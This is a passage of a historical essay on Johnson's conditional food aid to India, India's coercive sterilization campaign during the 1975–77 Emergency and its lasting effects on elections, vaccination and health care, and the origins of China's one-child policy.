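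A year later, with the state of Bihar in severe drought, Freeman recommended sending another 1.2 million tons. In a telephone call quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Johnson told Freeman that his memorandum gave the best arguments he had ever seen for refusing. India had not kept its promises on investment and fertilizer, and it was discouraging farmers from growing more by buying their grain below the market price. Johnson told Freeman to go slowly and to send a team to check each promise. Johnson released 900,000 tons that December, after two congressional teams had reported to him, according to India Before 91 (1966).

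Johnson had reasons for delay unrelated to Indian farms. American grain surpluses had run down, he faced a $135 billion budget, and voters had just punished his party in the November 1966 elections. He also resented Indian criticism of his war in Vietnam. In a call recorded in the Miller Center's *No "One-Way Deal"* (1966), he insisted that no agreement with India could be a "one-way deal", and that November he complained to Freeman that Indira Gandhi took American food and then gave him hell. Later he wanted other donors to match American aid. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, Rostow reported that the advisers had trouble defining "matching" but thought there was now enough of it to justify another million tons.

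Population policy was part of the pressure, though probably a smaller part than farming. Johnson said publicly that developing countries short of food must put more of their resources into voluntary family planning. In the Food for Peace Act of 1966, Congress told the president to consider what countries were doing about population growth as well as food production. Joseph Califano, one of Johnson's aides, later recalled him refusing to waste foreign aid on countries that would not deal with their own population problems. Yet Johnson did not mention birth control when he went through India's broken promises in a call with Freeman in November 1966. *Human Carrying Capacity and Human Health* describes a faster family planning campaign as the condition for the wheat, which leaves out most of what he asked for. He did not ask for compulsory measures in either the public statement or the November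 call.

The short tether was coercive even when Johnson was demanding sensible farm policy, because if the ministers he was pressuring in Delhi had refused, people in Bihar would have gone without food.

Writers disagree about Johnson's motives and results. According to The Packer's *How an American With a Knack for Math Saved India From Famine*, his national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told the historian Dennis Kux that the president's involvement came from "his hatred of poverty". The Globalist calls the policy constructive and quotes an Indian official who said that his country's grain reserves were in the elevators of Kansas. The historian Robert Rakove is much more critical. Devpolicy Blog's *Development, dams and dilemmas* (2023), a review of Rakove's work, describes Johnson as readier than Kennedy to use aid as a bargaining chip. Rakove finds that Johnson's tactics caused deep resentment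 among India's elite and arguably pushed the country towards the Soviet Union.

Subramaniam had wanted much the same farm reforms before Johnson demanded them. American pressure may have helped him win arguments in the Indian cabinet, but it is hard to say how much later he would have won them without it.

### What India grew

India's harvests recovered quickly once the rains returned. Grain output rose from 72 million tons in 1965–66 to 95 million in 1967–68 and 108 million in 1970–71, according to official figures. Louis Bean's forecast that output would stay below 96 million tons held for two harvests after the drought. The wheat crop more than doubled in five years, largely because farmers in Punjab and neighbouring states planted the high-yielding varieties that the Paddocks had thought inadequate.

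India announced on 29 December 1971 that it was cancelling all grain imports from the United States, which had suspended economic aid over that year's war with Pakistan, according to The Critical Indian's *Bihar Famine and American Diplomacy* (2020). After poor harvests in 1972 and 1974, India again bought grain on the world market. In March 1975, NZPA-Reuter's *'Leave poorest to starve' argued* reported that some American academics wanted rich countries to stop trying to feed the poorest, with India and Bangladesh as their leading examples. Indian farmers then harvested a record 121 million tons of grain in 1975–76.

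India needed help for some years, but the Paddocks treated it as a country that could never be saved. It now grows more than 330 million tons of grain a year, nearly four times its best harvest before the drought, while its population has roughly tripled. It also exports more rice than any other country. Yet about a third of its young children are too short for their age, a sign of long undernourishment, because many families still cannot get an adequate diet.

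## India's sterilization campaign of 1976–77

In April 1976, during a record harvest, India's health minister declared that population growth had become a crisis. The fear of famine had eased by then, and ministers spoke mainly of poverty. Over the next twelve months, surgeons performed more than eight million sterilizations, more than any country had ever carried out in a year. About three-quarters were on men. The campaign relied mostly on camps, payments and targets that earlier governments had developed over two decades for a programme they called voluntary.

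### Camps and payments before 1975

The 1952 programme began with a few clinics in towns. *India's Population Policy*, a World Bank staff paper (Gulhati 1977), dates the first big change to 1963, when the government adopted an "extension approach", under which workers went out to find clients instead of waiting for them.

*The Prehistory of Turkman Gate*, an extract from Prakash's history of the Emergency, describes the methods of the sterilization programme run by Colonel B. N. Raina, an army doctor who wanted quick results. In mobile camps, a surgeon could perform a vasectomy in fifteen minutes under local anaesthetic, and the organizers created a carnival atmosphere so that men would go along with the crowd. After doctors performed 172,000 sterilizations in 1962, the health ministry encouraged the use of mobile vans to reach patients in institutions for tuberculosis, leprosy and mental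 illness, who could not easily refuse.

In 1966, the central government began paying the states 11 rupees for each intrauterine device, 30 for each vasectomy and 40 for each tubectomy, the sterilization operation on women. The states divided the money among patients, staff and motivators. Bihar had met only 12 percent of its target for intrauterine devices until then. When drought struck the state in 1966–67, 100,000 people came forward, and 200,000 came the next year, most of them for sterilization, which paid more.

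The historian Marika Vicziany used such evidence in "Coercion in a Soft State" (1982) to argue that the programme had never been truly voluntary. People facing destitution accepted the operation for the money, and many motivators were local magnates whom a poor family could hardly defy. She is right that consent under such conditions means little, but the consequences of refusing still changed between 1967 and 1976. A labourer who stayed away from a camp in 1967 went without a payment, but in 1976 he could, in some places, lose his subsidized food.

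Some states began to move from payments to penalties in the late 1960s. Kerala and Mysore started refusing maternity leave to government employees with three or more children, and Maharashtra proposed denying medical treatment to families of that size. The planning minister, Asoka Mehta, who later went to prison for opposing the Emergency, called population growth "the enemy at the gate" and said that, as in all wars, "some will get hurt". Yet the cabinet rejected Sripati Chandrasekhar's plan for compulsory sterilization.

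From 1971, district officials ran much bigger camps. They had targets to meet and ordered junior staff from other departments to help fill the camps. Sterilizations rose from 1.3 million in 1970–71 to 3.1 million in 1972–73, then fell below a million the following year after the oil crisis squeezed the budget. In April 1975, two months before the Emergency, the government's family planning council proposed to renew the drive with higher payments.

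### What the Emergency changed

On 12 June 1975, a court found Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral misconduct, and on the night of 25 June she declared the Emergency. As Scott recounts in *Gender and Power*, the authorities jailed opposition politicians without trial and censored the press. People with complaints about sterilization camps could no longer expect a newspaper to print them or an opposition member to raise them in parliament.

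These powers did not immediately produce a sterilization campaign. Surgeons performed 2.6 million operations in 1975–76, slightly more than the target but fewer than in 1972–73. The student historian Hannah Johnson writes in *Questions of Ethics* that the prime minister's twenty-point economic programme did not mention family planning.

Her younger son, Sanjay, made it part of his own five-point programme. Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations* lists the other points as planting trees, abolishing dowries, ending illiteracy and clearing slums. Sanjay Gandhi held no government post, but his mother let him use much of her authority. *Theorizing the Relation between State Capacity and Symbolic Power*, a study based on the later official inquiry's reports, describes his reputation for ruthlessly punishing anyone who defied him. State leaders keen to please him raised the targets that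 Delhi had set them.

Karan Singh, the health minister, announced a National Population Policy on 16 April 1976. The text is in NPTEL's *Population Policy Statement by Dr. Karan Singh*, part of an Indian online course. Singh said that India faced "a population explosion of crisis dimensions" and that it was not practical to wait for education and economic development to lower the birth rate, because "the time factor is so pressing". His statement contains the first three steps of the argument from emergency.

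Less than two years earlier, Singh had told a United Nations conference in Bucharest that development was the best contraceptive. Subramanian Swamy, an opposition member, criticized him for this in the upper house of parliament in December 1974 (Rajya Sabha 1974). Swamy cited a World Bank warning that India's long-run prosperity depended above all on effective population control. Alarm about population therefore extended beyond the Gandhi family and its party.

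Singh decided against proposing a national law on compulsory sterilization because many parts of the country lacked the doctors and administrators to enforce one. Berelson had pointed out this obstacle in 1969. In the text that NPTEL reproduces, Singh rejected such a law only "for the time being". He left the states free to pass their own, and advised those that did to set the limit at three children and apply it to people of every caste and creed.

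He also gave the states reasons to be strict. The central government would tie 8 percent of its aid for state plans to the states' family planning results, and the prime minister would write to every chief minister. States that reduced their birth rates would not lose seats in parliament, because the government would allocate seats by the 1971 census until 2001. From May, the central government would pay 150 rupees for the sterilization of someone with two children or fewer, 100 for someone with three and 70 for someone with more. These sums also had to cover drugs and dressings.

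In November 1976 Parliament passed the Forty-second Amendment to the constitution, which included the freeze on seats. The amendment also added population control and family planning to the subjects on which both Delhi and the states could make laws. Public health had previously belonged to the states, so the central government now had a clear power to pass the law that Singh had put off, but it never used that power. The change took effect only in January 1977, after most of the year's operations, so it can explain little of what happened.

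### How a target reached the village

For 1976–77, the central government set Bihar a target of 300,000 sterilizations. Bihar's chief secretary, the state's most senior civil servant, then sent the officials in charge of its divisions a letter setting out penalties for health staff who missed their targets. Staff who fell short would receive a formal censure. Those who achieved less than 75 percent of their target would lose pay rises, and those below 50 percent would lose their jobs. *Understanding the Paradox of Primary Health Care Use* (Sur, 2021) quotes the letter.

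A health worker with a quota of 100 therefore needed 50 patients to keep his job and 75 to keep his pay rise. Patients counted toward the quota whether or not they wanted the operation. Bihar reported 680,000 sterilizations that year, four times as many as the year before.

In Uttar Pradesh, the state withheld the June 1976 wages of more than 24,000 health employees who had missed their quotas for the quarter. It paid staff who exceeded their quotas six rupees for each extra patient. Teachers and revenue officials often had to help find patients too. The Indian researchers Panandiker, Bishnoi and Sharma described the routine in a 1978 study that Sur draws on. Family planning workers toured the villages, usually in government vehicles, and trucks carried people to camps at markets and fairs. The staff served tea and snacks before the operations and made sure nobody slipped away. They told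 people that sterilization was quick and safe, and quietly told hesitant clients it could be reversed.

Officials soon put meeting the sterilization target ahead of its purpose, which was to reduce births. Haryana ordered that no government employee was exempt from sterilization just because his wife had an intrauterine device or the couple used condoms. These couples were already avoiding births, but they didn't count toward the state's sterilization total.

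Members of the public who refused sterilization could lose loans, free medical treatment, a child's school allowance or a government job. A deputy health minister listed these penalties in parliament in August 1976 and, as Scott points out, called the things people would lose "privileges". In some places, people also had to show a sterilization certificate to get subsidized food or water for their fields.

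The three researchers also asked sterilized people in four northern and central states why they had had the operation. Only about 19 percent said they had done so on their own initiative. About 72 percent cited the influence of government officials and 58 percent cited health workers, so many must have named both. Nobody mentioned the money, although Karan Singh had claimed that payments had a significant effect, particularly on the poor. Some people may have been ashamed to admit being paid, but the answers still suggest that by 1976 pressure from officials mattered more than cash.

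### Trading fertility for a plot in Delhi

The slum clearances gave officials in Delhi another thing to withhold from people who refused sterilization. During the Emergency, they demolished poor neighbourhoods and moved about 700,000 people to colonies on the outskirts. In mid-April 1976, within days of Karan Singh's announcement, they were clearing homes around Turkman Gate, in the old walled city, and a sterilization clinic had opened nearby. When residents protested, police fired on them and killed several people. The death toll is still disputed.

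Families who lost their homes needed somewhere to build, and officials would often give a plot only to people who had a sterilization certificate. The anthropologist Emma Tarlo read the housing authority's files and interviewed the residents of one colony for *Unsettling Memories* (2003). A government sweeper told her that he had agreed to the operation when his officers made his job depend on it. "I had to save my job and bring up my family," he said. In another family, the men had kept officials away from their wives, but while the men were out, the women accepted sterilization in return for food and other basic goods.

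Scott reports that Tarlo was most struck by how many residents never mentioned whether they had wanted more children. They talked about the operation as a requirement for a house or a job. Some families avoided it by paying someone poorer to have it, then claimed the plot as that person's motivators. Officials counted one more acceptor, and the pressure passed from one poor household to an even poorer one.

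Many people hid if they had no job or plot of land at stake. One worker told Tarlo that he left his house only when he had to, and that his employer encouraged him to stay at home. People avoided hospitals, schools and government offices, where they might have to show a sterilization certificate or get one.

### Maharashtra's bill and the raid on Uttawar

Maharashtra accepted Karan Singh's invitation to legislate. According to Hannah Johnson, its bill would have required the man in any family with three or more children to be sterilized within 180 days of the third birth. If his partner became pregnant afterwards, she would have an abortion and he would have a second operation. Men who refused would face prison and still be sterilized. These measures were a harsh solution to the problem of unlicensed pregnancies, which Boulding had left unsolved.

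The central government sent the bill back for review without rejecting it, and it had not become law when the Emergency ended. Gulhati thinks the government could not sustain its move towards compulsion and had reversed it before the election of March 1977. Maharashtra reported 833,000 sterilizations in 1976–77, about a third more than the year before. This was one of the smallest increases among the large states.

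The worst violence happened without such a law. In the Haryana village of Uttawar, around 800 people had refused to cooperate with the programme. Late in 1976, officials cut off electricity to buildings in the area and registered false cases of firearm possession against villagers. Police then raided Uttawar with rifles and tear gas. They took many of the men to a police station and sent 180 of them for vasectomies. One man protested that he had only one child, a daughter. The doctor refused to operate on him but gave in to police pressure, and several medical staff later confirmed this account. The official inquiry concluded that local authorities had planned the raid because the village had resisted them.

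Uttawar was an extreme case but not the only one. After protests that October in Muzaffarnagar, Uttar Pradesh, police seized rickshaw drivers and stall owners and forced them to have vasectomies. When the rioting continued, they rounded up more people, including two men over 75 and two boys under 18. By then the police were using the operation as a punishment, and sterilizing these men and boys could have done little to lower India's birth rate.

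### What the inquiry counted

The government that took office after the election appointed J. C. Shah, a retired chief justice, to investigate abuses during the Emergency. His commission's final report reached parliament in August 1978. *Data on Sterilization* (India's Ministry of Home Affairs, 2025), a written answer to a member of parliament, repeats the report's figures. The table below uses them for the two Emergency years and official totals for the years before and after.

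| Year, April to March | Sterilizations (millions) |
|---|---|
| 1970–71 | 1.3 |
| 1972–73 | 3.1 |
| 1973–74 | 0.9 |
| 1974–75 | 1.4 |
| 1975–76 | 2.6 |
| 1976–77 | 8.1 |
| 1977–78 | 0.9 |

Later yearbooks put the total number of sterilizations for 1976–77 at 8.3 million. Surgeons performed 1.7 million operations in September 1976 alone, as many as in an average year of the preceding decade.

The commission received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to sterilization (Sur gives 1,778), or about one for every 6,000 operations over the two years. The true number could be higher, because the camps provided no aftercare and people often went home to villages where nobody kept records. It could also be lower, because the surgery may not have caused every death that families reported. The commission also received 548 complaints that unmarried people had been sterilized.

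The 548 complaints are a poor guide to how many people should never have had the operation. The commission reported that doctors in Uttar Pradesh alone sterilized 11,434 people who had fewer than two children. A doctor also told the commission that civil officers eager to fill their quotas habitually dismissed doctors' objections.

We cannot tell from these counts how many of the eight million operations were forced, because clerks recorded both willing and coerced patients as acceptors. Some patients wanted no more children and would have come anyway, as more than two million people had the year before, while others had the operation to keep their wages.

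### Alarm or unchecked power?

Historians disagree about what drove the campaign. In *Storming the Citadels of Poverty*, Williams (2014) uses the Shah Commission's archive to argue that the government saw family planning as a "technocratic fix" for poverty. Economists and planners had long told it that India could not develop without controlling its population. In her view, people who remember only arbitrary "excess" have forgotten this motive. Matthew Connelly, in *Fatal Misconception* (2008), traces the idea to an international movement of demographers, foundations and birth-control campaigners, in which educated Indians participated fully.

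Their work explains why a government with emergency powers would choose sterilization as a way to fight poverty. It explains the timing less well. Officials and experts had been warning about population for years, yet sterilizations fell below a million in 1973–74. Alarm also doesn't explain why the states responded so differently to the same announcement in April 1976.

| State or territory | Sterilizations, 1975–76 | Delhi's target, 1976–77 | Sterilizations, 1976–77 |
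|---|---|---|---|
| Madhya Pradesh | 112,000 | 267,500 | 1,001,000 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 128,000 | 400,000 | 837,000 |
| Delhi | 22,500 | 29,000 | 138,500 |
| Haryana | 57,900 | 52,000 | 222,000 |
| Karnataka | 120,700 | 244,500 | 488,900 |
| Kerala | 156,600 | 222,500 | 206,600 |

These figures, also from India's Ministry of Home Affairs, suggest that central targets were only part of the pressure. Haryana's target was lower than the previous year's 74,300, but the state carried out more than four times as many sterilizations as its new target required. Kerala missed its target. Delhi sent letters congratulating officials who had met their quotas and urging them to continue. Scott quotes a Reuters dispatch from the time, which reported that the targets had become "something of a national game".

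Davidson Gwatkin, in "Political Will and Family Planning" (1979), found that a state's distance from New Delhi could account for two-thirds of the variation in sterilizations among the states. The usual explanation is that Sanjay Gandhi's influence was strongest in the north. Sur confirmed with data from earlier years that distance had not mattered in this way before, which counts against the idea that northern states had always sterilized more people. But Karnataka, far to the south, also quadrupled its total, so ambitious officials could raise sterilizations without Sanjay Gandhi nearby.

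On this evidence, ambition and fear among officials explain most of the campaign's scale, and the lack of any check on them explains much of its cruelty. Alarm about population growth had led to the build-up of staff and camps, and it provided a respectable reason for orders that might otherwise have shocked the people who had to carry them out. A government with the same powers and no worries about population would probably still have cleared slums and jailed its opponents, but would have had little reason to sterilize eight million people. In the late 1960s, however, a cabinet that had heard much the same warnings, but still faced a free press and an active opposition, refused to make sterilization compulsory.

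## The 1977 backlash and its long effects on Indian health care

In January 1977, Indira Gandhi unexpectedly called an election, released opposition leaders from jail and lifted press censorship. The sterilization campaign stopped almost at once. In March, voters removed her Congress party from national office for the first time since independence. She and Sanjay lost their own races.

### What the voters were judging

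Congress fell from 352 seats to 154. It lost almost all its seats in the north, where sterilizations had generally risen most, and kept most of its seats in the south.

| State or territory | Sterilizations in 1976–77 as a multiple of 1975–76 | Seats Congress won in 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Madhya Pradesh | 8.9 | 1 of 40 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 6.5 | 0 of 85 |
| Delhi | 6.2 | 0 of 7 |
| Karnataka | 4.1 | 26 of 28 |
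| Haryana | 3.8 | 0 of 10 |
| Kerala | 1.3 | 11 of 20 (its allies won the rest) |

Pelras and Renk (2022), in *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations*, found the same pattern across India's larger states. The further a state had exceeded its sterilization target, the more of its seats Congress lost between 1971 and 1977. By a count they cite, leading newspapers ran 274 articles that treated family planning as a problem in the six weeks before the vote. Opposition supporters had a slogan that people understood as a call to vote Indira out and save their manhood.

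Sterilizations rose about as steeply in Karnataka, in the south, as in Haryana, in the north, yet Congress won nearly every seat in Karnataka and none in Haryana. The parties that combined against Congress as the Janata coalition were much stronger in the north, and by running together they stopped splitting the opposition vote. Congress's share of the national vote fell from about 44 percent to 35, a heavy loss but much smaller than its loss of seats.

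The Emergency's other abuses were also worse where sterilization was worse. Pelras and Renk divided sixteen states into halves by how far they had exceeded their sterilization targets, and counted the complaints later made to the Shah Commission. The more coercive half produced over four times as many complaints per person about family planning as the other half, and about 1.7 times as many about arrests, detention and abuse of power. Comparing states by sterilization therefore also partly compares them by these other grievances.

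Sterilization probably lost Congress more northern votes than any other single abuse, since most villagers had no direct experience of censorship or the Delhi slum clearances. But nobody has separated its effect on the defeat from that of other causes. Researchers also disagree about how long the anger lasted. Indira Gandhi was back in office by January 1980, but Sur (2022) reports in *The Legacy of Authoritarianism in a Democracy* that Congress candidates did worse in later elections where the sterilization campaign had been harsher. Pelras and Renk see the effect clearly in 1977 but not afterwards, except perhaps in 1989, when a corruption scandal was hurting the party.

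### From vasectomy to tubectomy

Sterilizations fell from more than eight million in 1976–77 to 0.9 million the next year. Vasectomies alone fell from 6.2 million to fewer than 200,000. The new government renamed the Department of Family Planning the Department of Family Welfare. Karan Singh, who had announced the 1976 policy, later said that family planning had become "a dirty word".

When the programme recovered, it shifted from sterilizing men to sterilizing women, which was a more complicated and riskier operation. A vasectomy patient could go home the same day, but a tubectomy at that time was abdominal surgery that required four days to a week in hospital. In the 2015–16 national health survey, cited by Outlook India, 36 percent of married women relied on their own sterilization to prevent pregnancy and only 0.3 percent relied on their husband's.

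The Emergency only partly explains India's shift to female sterilization. Women already made up nearly half of those sterilized in 1975–76, and officials favoured vasectomy the following year largely because it was quick enough for temporary camps. In most other countries, too, far more women than men are sterilized. But India's vasectomies fell by 97 percent in a year, which did not happen in other countries, and its officials had good reason to avoid pressing men to be sterilized after 1977.

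After 1977, Indian governments continued to use sterilization camps, and they kept national targets until 1996. In January 2012, one doctor sterilized 53 women in two hours at a school in Araria, Bihar, with unqualified helpers and no running water. The memory of 1976 has protected men more than women. In 2020, a state government threatened to suspend the pay of health workers who missed their targets for male sterilization, then withdrew the order when critics compared it to the Emergency.

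### Younger and older siblings

If people stopped trusting the health workers who had pushed them into sterilization, they might also have refused other care from them. Pelras and Renk looked for this in a 1982 survey of rural households that recorded whether each child had been vaccinated. They compared children born after April 1976 with their older siblings, and then with older children in the same village.

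They scored each state by how far it had exceeded the central government's sterilization target. A state that exactly met its target scores 0, one that performed twice as many scores 1, and Haryana scores about 3.3. They then tested whether younger children fell further behind their older siblings in high-scoring states than in low-scoring ones. Because siblings share a mother, lasting differences between mothers, such as schooling or caste, cannot produce the result.

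For each additional point on the scale, the younger children were 14 percentage points less likely to have had any vaccine, in a sample where 75 percent had received one. They were 7 points less likely to have had the triple vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, which only 20 percent of the sample had received. Mothers breastfed for as long as before, so they do not seem to have become less careful about their children's health in general. Clinics and health staff also did not become scarcer in the more coercive states than elsewhere.

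The study's weak point is that it compares only sixteen states. Once Pelras and Renk allow for that, the result for the triple vaccine among siblings could easily be chance (p = 0.23), and the comparison within villages is borderline (p = 0.06). The result for any vaccine is statistically much stronger, but the end of smallpox vaccination could have biased it. Health workers stopped vaccinating against smallpox once the disease was gone, so children born in the late 1970s had one fewer vaccine to receive. If the more coercive states had relied more on smallpox vaccination, their vaccination rates would have fallen more than other states' rates, whatever parents thought of the government.

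The journal version, *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* (2023), measures coercion by district instead of by state and again finds a substantial fall in immunizations. This broadens the support for the finding, which remains the best evidence that the campaign damaged a health programme unrelated to birth control.

### Vaccination and clinics forty years later

In *Why is the Vaccination Rate Low in India?*, Sur (2021) makes the bolder claim that the damage was still visible in 2015–16. Using a national survey from those years that covered children under five, he compared states by how much their sterilizations had jumped in 1976–77.

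Simply comparing states could mislead, because officials may have used more force where people already avoided government health workers. Sur therefore used only the part of the jump that he could predict from each state capital's distance from New Delhi, a method economists call instrumental variables. The method works if being near Delhi affected vaccination only by exposing a state to Sanjay Gandhi's campaign.

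On this estimate, the average jump in sterilizations lowered completion of the recommended vaccines by 8.1 percentage points, when the average completion rate was 32.1 percent. The simple comparison gave a fall of about 3 points. Sur confirmed that distance had not mattered before 1976 and found that it did not predict the increase in operations on women in 1976–77. The second finding supports the idea that distance captures Sanjay Gandhi's influence over vasectomies.

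Those checks do not rule out other reasons why distance from Delhi might be related to vaccination. The states around Delhi differ from the south in ways that long predate the Emergency. In the 1982 survey, mothers in the more coercive states were less likely to be able to read and had married younger, and most had finished any schooling they had well before 1976. Sur adjusts for the education of today's mothers and for the number of doctors and hospitals, but a long history of weaker schools and clinics may affect vaccination in ways those adjustments do not capture.

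His result for child deaths makes this worry more serious. He estimates that average exposure to the campaign raised a child's chance of dying before five by 2.7 percentage points, against an average of 4.5 percent. If missed vaccinations were the only cause, roughly one in three of the children who missed them would have had to die. Sur also finds more home births and fewer check-ups in pregnancy, which could account for some of the deaths. But an effect this large suggests that distance from Delhi also reflects other reasons why children in the north die young.

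Sur's *Understanding Vaccine Hesitancy*, a 2023 revision of the paper, also compares places on either side of a geographic boundary. This accounts better for old regional differences, since near neighbours share much of their history. It does not rule out differences in how well the governments on the two sides have run their health services since.

Sur again used distance from Delhi in his study of where households go for treatment. The average jump in sterilizations was associated with an 18.6-point fall in the use of government health facilities, compared with average use of 44.2 percent. In a separate survey from 2011–12, people in the more exposed states had less confidence in government doctors and more in private ones, although most private providers in India have no medical qualification.

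Among households that avoided government clinics, complaints about distance, opening hours or absent staff generally did not vary with the intensity of the sterilization campaign. Complaints about poor care were more common where the campaign had been more intense. These complaints may reflect memories of 1976, or government clinics in those states may give worse care now. Sur also ran the analysis by constituency, using the fall in the Congress vote in 1977 as a proxy for sterilization. This assumes that the vote was mainly about sterilization, which cannot be established from the election results. Sur told his funder that his three papers on the Emergency were all still under review, so these estimates deserve more caution than those in the journal study.

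### Murder and reported rape

In the most recent work, *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence*, Singh and Vincent (2026) collected police records for 199 districts from 1972 to 2013. They compared how crime changed after 1976 in districts above and below the median increase in the share of couples sterilized, which was 3.4-fold.

Murders rose 17 percent more, and reported rapes 33 percent more, in the districts with the steeper increases. Property crime did not change comparably, so a general improvement in police record-keeping probably doesn't explain the difference. Most of the offenders were too young to have been sterilized in 1976. Singh and Vincent suggest that the campaign humiliated men and threatened their position in the family, and that boys who grew up around them absorbed harsher attitudes toward women. In surveys more than twenty years later, more people in these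 districts accepted wife-beating, and men reported lower life satisfaction.

The figure for rape is hard to interpret. Across the whole sample, police recorded about 6 rapes a year per million people before the campaign and an average of 22 afterwards, and much of that increase may reflect women's greater readiness to go to the police. If that readiness grew modestly faster in some districts than in others, the difference could produce the 33 percent figure. Singh and Vincent's 2024 version used a different measure of exposure and put the rise in reported rapes at 22 percent. In an article on that version, they thought better reporting was unlikely to be the cause, but they now say they cannot rule it out. Murder is much harder to hide, but the district records do not give the victims' sex, so the rise in murders cannot show that women were the targets.

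Only four years of records precede the campaign, so it is hard to be sure that the two groups of districts had been following the same trend. The claim about masculinity is plausible, but it depends on attitudes that nobody measured before 1976.

### Distrust or an older divide

Sur attributes these results to distrust, and so do Pelras and Renk. The ministry that had run the sterilization campaign launched India's national immunization programme in 1978. The village health workers who asked parents to bring their children for injections were often the same ones who had brought people to the sterilization camps. When polio spread across northern India in 2002, some parents refused the drops because they had heard that the vaccine would sterilize their children. Similar rumours circulated about the Covid vaccines.

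Demand for vaccines was low in Haryana, where the sterilization campaign had gone furthest beyond its target. Vaccines were free and reached even remote villages, but only 39 percent of children had received the measles vaccine by their parents' account, according to *Selecting the Most Effective Nudge* (Banerjee, Chandrasekhar, Dalpath and colleagues, 2021), a study done with the state government.

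Yet such rumours predate the Emergency. In 1960, one kept S. K. Khan from holding her meeting in Mahomedpur. The campaign gave people a much better reason to believe them, but some of the distrust already existed. In Sur's survey, mothers in the more exposed states who gave birth at home said that a hospital birth was not customary or not necessary, or that their families would not allow it. An old regional custom would explain those answers at least as well as a memory of 1976.

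If the divide is older, records from before 1976 should show the same places already lagging in vaccination and clinic visits. If the campaign caused it, the gap should open afterwards, be widest in the families and villages where officials used force, and affect government services more than private ones. Pelras and Renk come closest to showing that a gap opened at the right time, and Sur's finding about private doctors fits distrust of the state. But none of these studies compares the grandchildren of men sterilized in 1976 with the grandchildren of neighbours who escaped, which would be the most direct test of whether families passed the distrust on. The case that vaccination fell soon after the campaign is fairly good, but the case that the campaign still lowers vaccination today is much weaker.

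### Whether coercion set family planning back a generation

The number of sterilizations in India recovered within about six years, although critics have long said that the Emergency set the family planning programme back by a generation, and Outlook India has asked whether it ever recovered. Annual sterilizations passed their pre-Emergency record of 3.1 million in the early 1980s, and surgeons still performed nearly four million in 2013–14. Fertility in India is now below replacement, as Muttreja points out in The Week's *50 years after Emergency India confronts its sterilisation past* (2025).

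A loss of several years still counts against the fourth step of the argument from emergency, that compulsion would work. Compared with the year before the campaign, there were about 5.5 million more sterilizations during the campaign and 1.7 million fewer the year after. An estimate of what force will achieve has to subtract the people it later frightens away from a voluntary programme. Some children may also have missed their vaccinations because of the campaign.

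The backlash among men lasted more than a generation. Vasectomy had been the main method of the Indian programme, but nearly forty years after the Emergency hardly any couples relied on it.

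## China's one-child policy

China's leaders, who faced no elections, kept compulsory limits on births for more than forty years, whereas Indian voters ended their government's sterilization campaign after about a year. China announced its best-known limit, one child per couple, nationally in 1980. By then, Chinese women were having fewer than half as many children as ten years earlier.

### Later, longer, fewer

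In 1957 Mao Zedong complained that China had plans for producing cloth, tables and steel but none for producing people. The Communist Party began acting on this idea in earnest in the early 1970s. *China's Population Policy In Historical Context* (White, 2016) describes how local officials who already had quotas for grain and steel began to receive quotas for babies.

The government called its campaign "later, longer, fewer". In the cities, women had to wait until at least 25 to marry and men until 27 or 28, while in the countryside the ages were 23 and 25. Couples had to leave at least four years between births. They could have two children in a city and three in a village.

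Scholars disagree about how voluntary the campaign was. *Assessing the impact of the “one-child policy” in China* describes it as mild, because couples could choose their own contraceptives. *Challenging Myths About China’s One-Child Policy* (2015) describes it as much harsher, based partly on interviews with people who had left for Hong Kong. Birth planning workers kept records of each woman's contraception and menstrual cycle. They harassed women who became pregnant without permission until they agreed to an abortion, and threatened to deny household registration to a child born over the quota, which would leave the child without ration coupons or a place at school.

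Emigrants may have worse stories than people who stay, but official statistics support their accounts. Between 1971 and 1973, the number of intrauterine devices inserted each year more than doubled, and sterilizations of women rose by nearly 70 percent. On a scale from information to force, the campaign reached at least the level of penalties.

China's total fertility rate fell from 5.81 in 1970 to 2.72 in 1978, according to Gu and Cai (2011). The urban rate was already about 1.5.

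### The missile scientist

In the spring of 1975, a Chinese delegation visited a technical university in the Netherlands. Geert Jan Olsder, a young mathematician, looked after one of the delegates, the missile scientist Song Jian. According to Waning, in *How the Chinese one-child policy sprouted by chance at the UT*, the two men ran out of conversation and went for a beer, and Olsder described his group's work on population. They met again in 1978 at a conference in Helsinki. The better-known version, which the columnist Matt Ridley takes from the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, begins with the Helsinki meeting.

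Olsder's group had drawn on the Club of Rome, whose 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* warned that the world would reach its limits within a century if population and consumption kept growing as they were. Olsder and Strijbos worked on a more abstract problem in *Population Planning; a Distributed Time Optimal Control Problem*. They asked how to use the birth rate to move a population from one age profile to another as quickly as possible. This approach was familiar to Song, who worked in control theory, the mathematics of steering machines.

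The calculation itself is ordinary demography. Let *W*(*a*, *t*) be the number of women aged *a* in year *t*, and *h*(*a*) the share of a woman's childbearing that falls at that age. The number of births in year *t* is then

*B*(*t*) = *β* × Σ *h*(*a*) *W*(*a*, *t*),

where *β* is the total fertility rate and the sum runs over the childbearing ages. A year later the survivors are all one year older, the new babies have joined them, and the calculation starts again. Since *h* and the death rates change slowly, almost everything depends on *β*.

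Song began sending his results to officials in late 1979, according to Wenxuecity (2024). He calculated that China would have 4.26 billion people by 2080 if Chinese women kept having three children each. A simplified example shows why the figure is so large. With *β* at 3 and replacement at 2.1, each generation is 1.43 times the size of the one before. If generations are 28 years apart, there are about three and a half per century.

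| Children per woman | Size of each generation compared with the last | Births a century later for every 100 now |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.43 | 357 |
| 2.1 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 30 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 7 |

Song and his colleagues then set a target of 700 million people or fewer by about 2080, which they claimed was the best population for China. The country already had nearly a billion people. Keyfitz (1982), in *Population and Employment in China*, calculated that even if fertility had dropped to replacement in 1980, momentum would have carried the population past 1.5 billion by 2075. Two children per couple would therefore have left China with more than twice the target population, so Song could present one child as the only solution.

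Song's argument for the one-child limit depended mostly on the population target. Someone who thought China could support 1.2 billion people, or who was content to reach 700 million in 2150, could accept all of his arithmetic and still reject the limit. China now has about 1.4 billion people, and they eat far better than its one billion people did in 1980.

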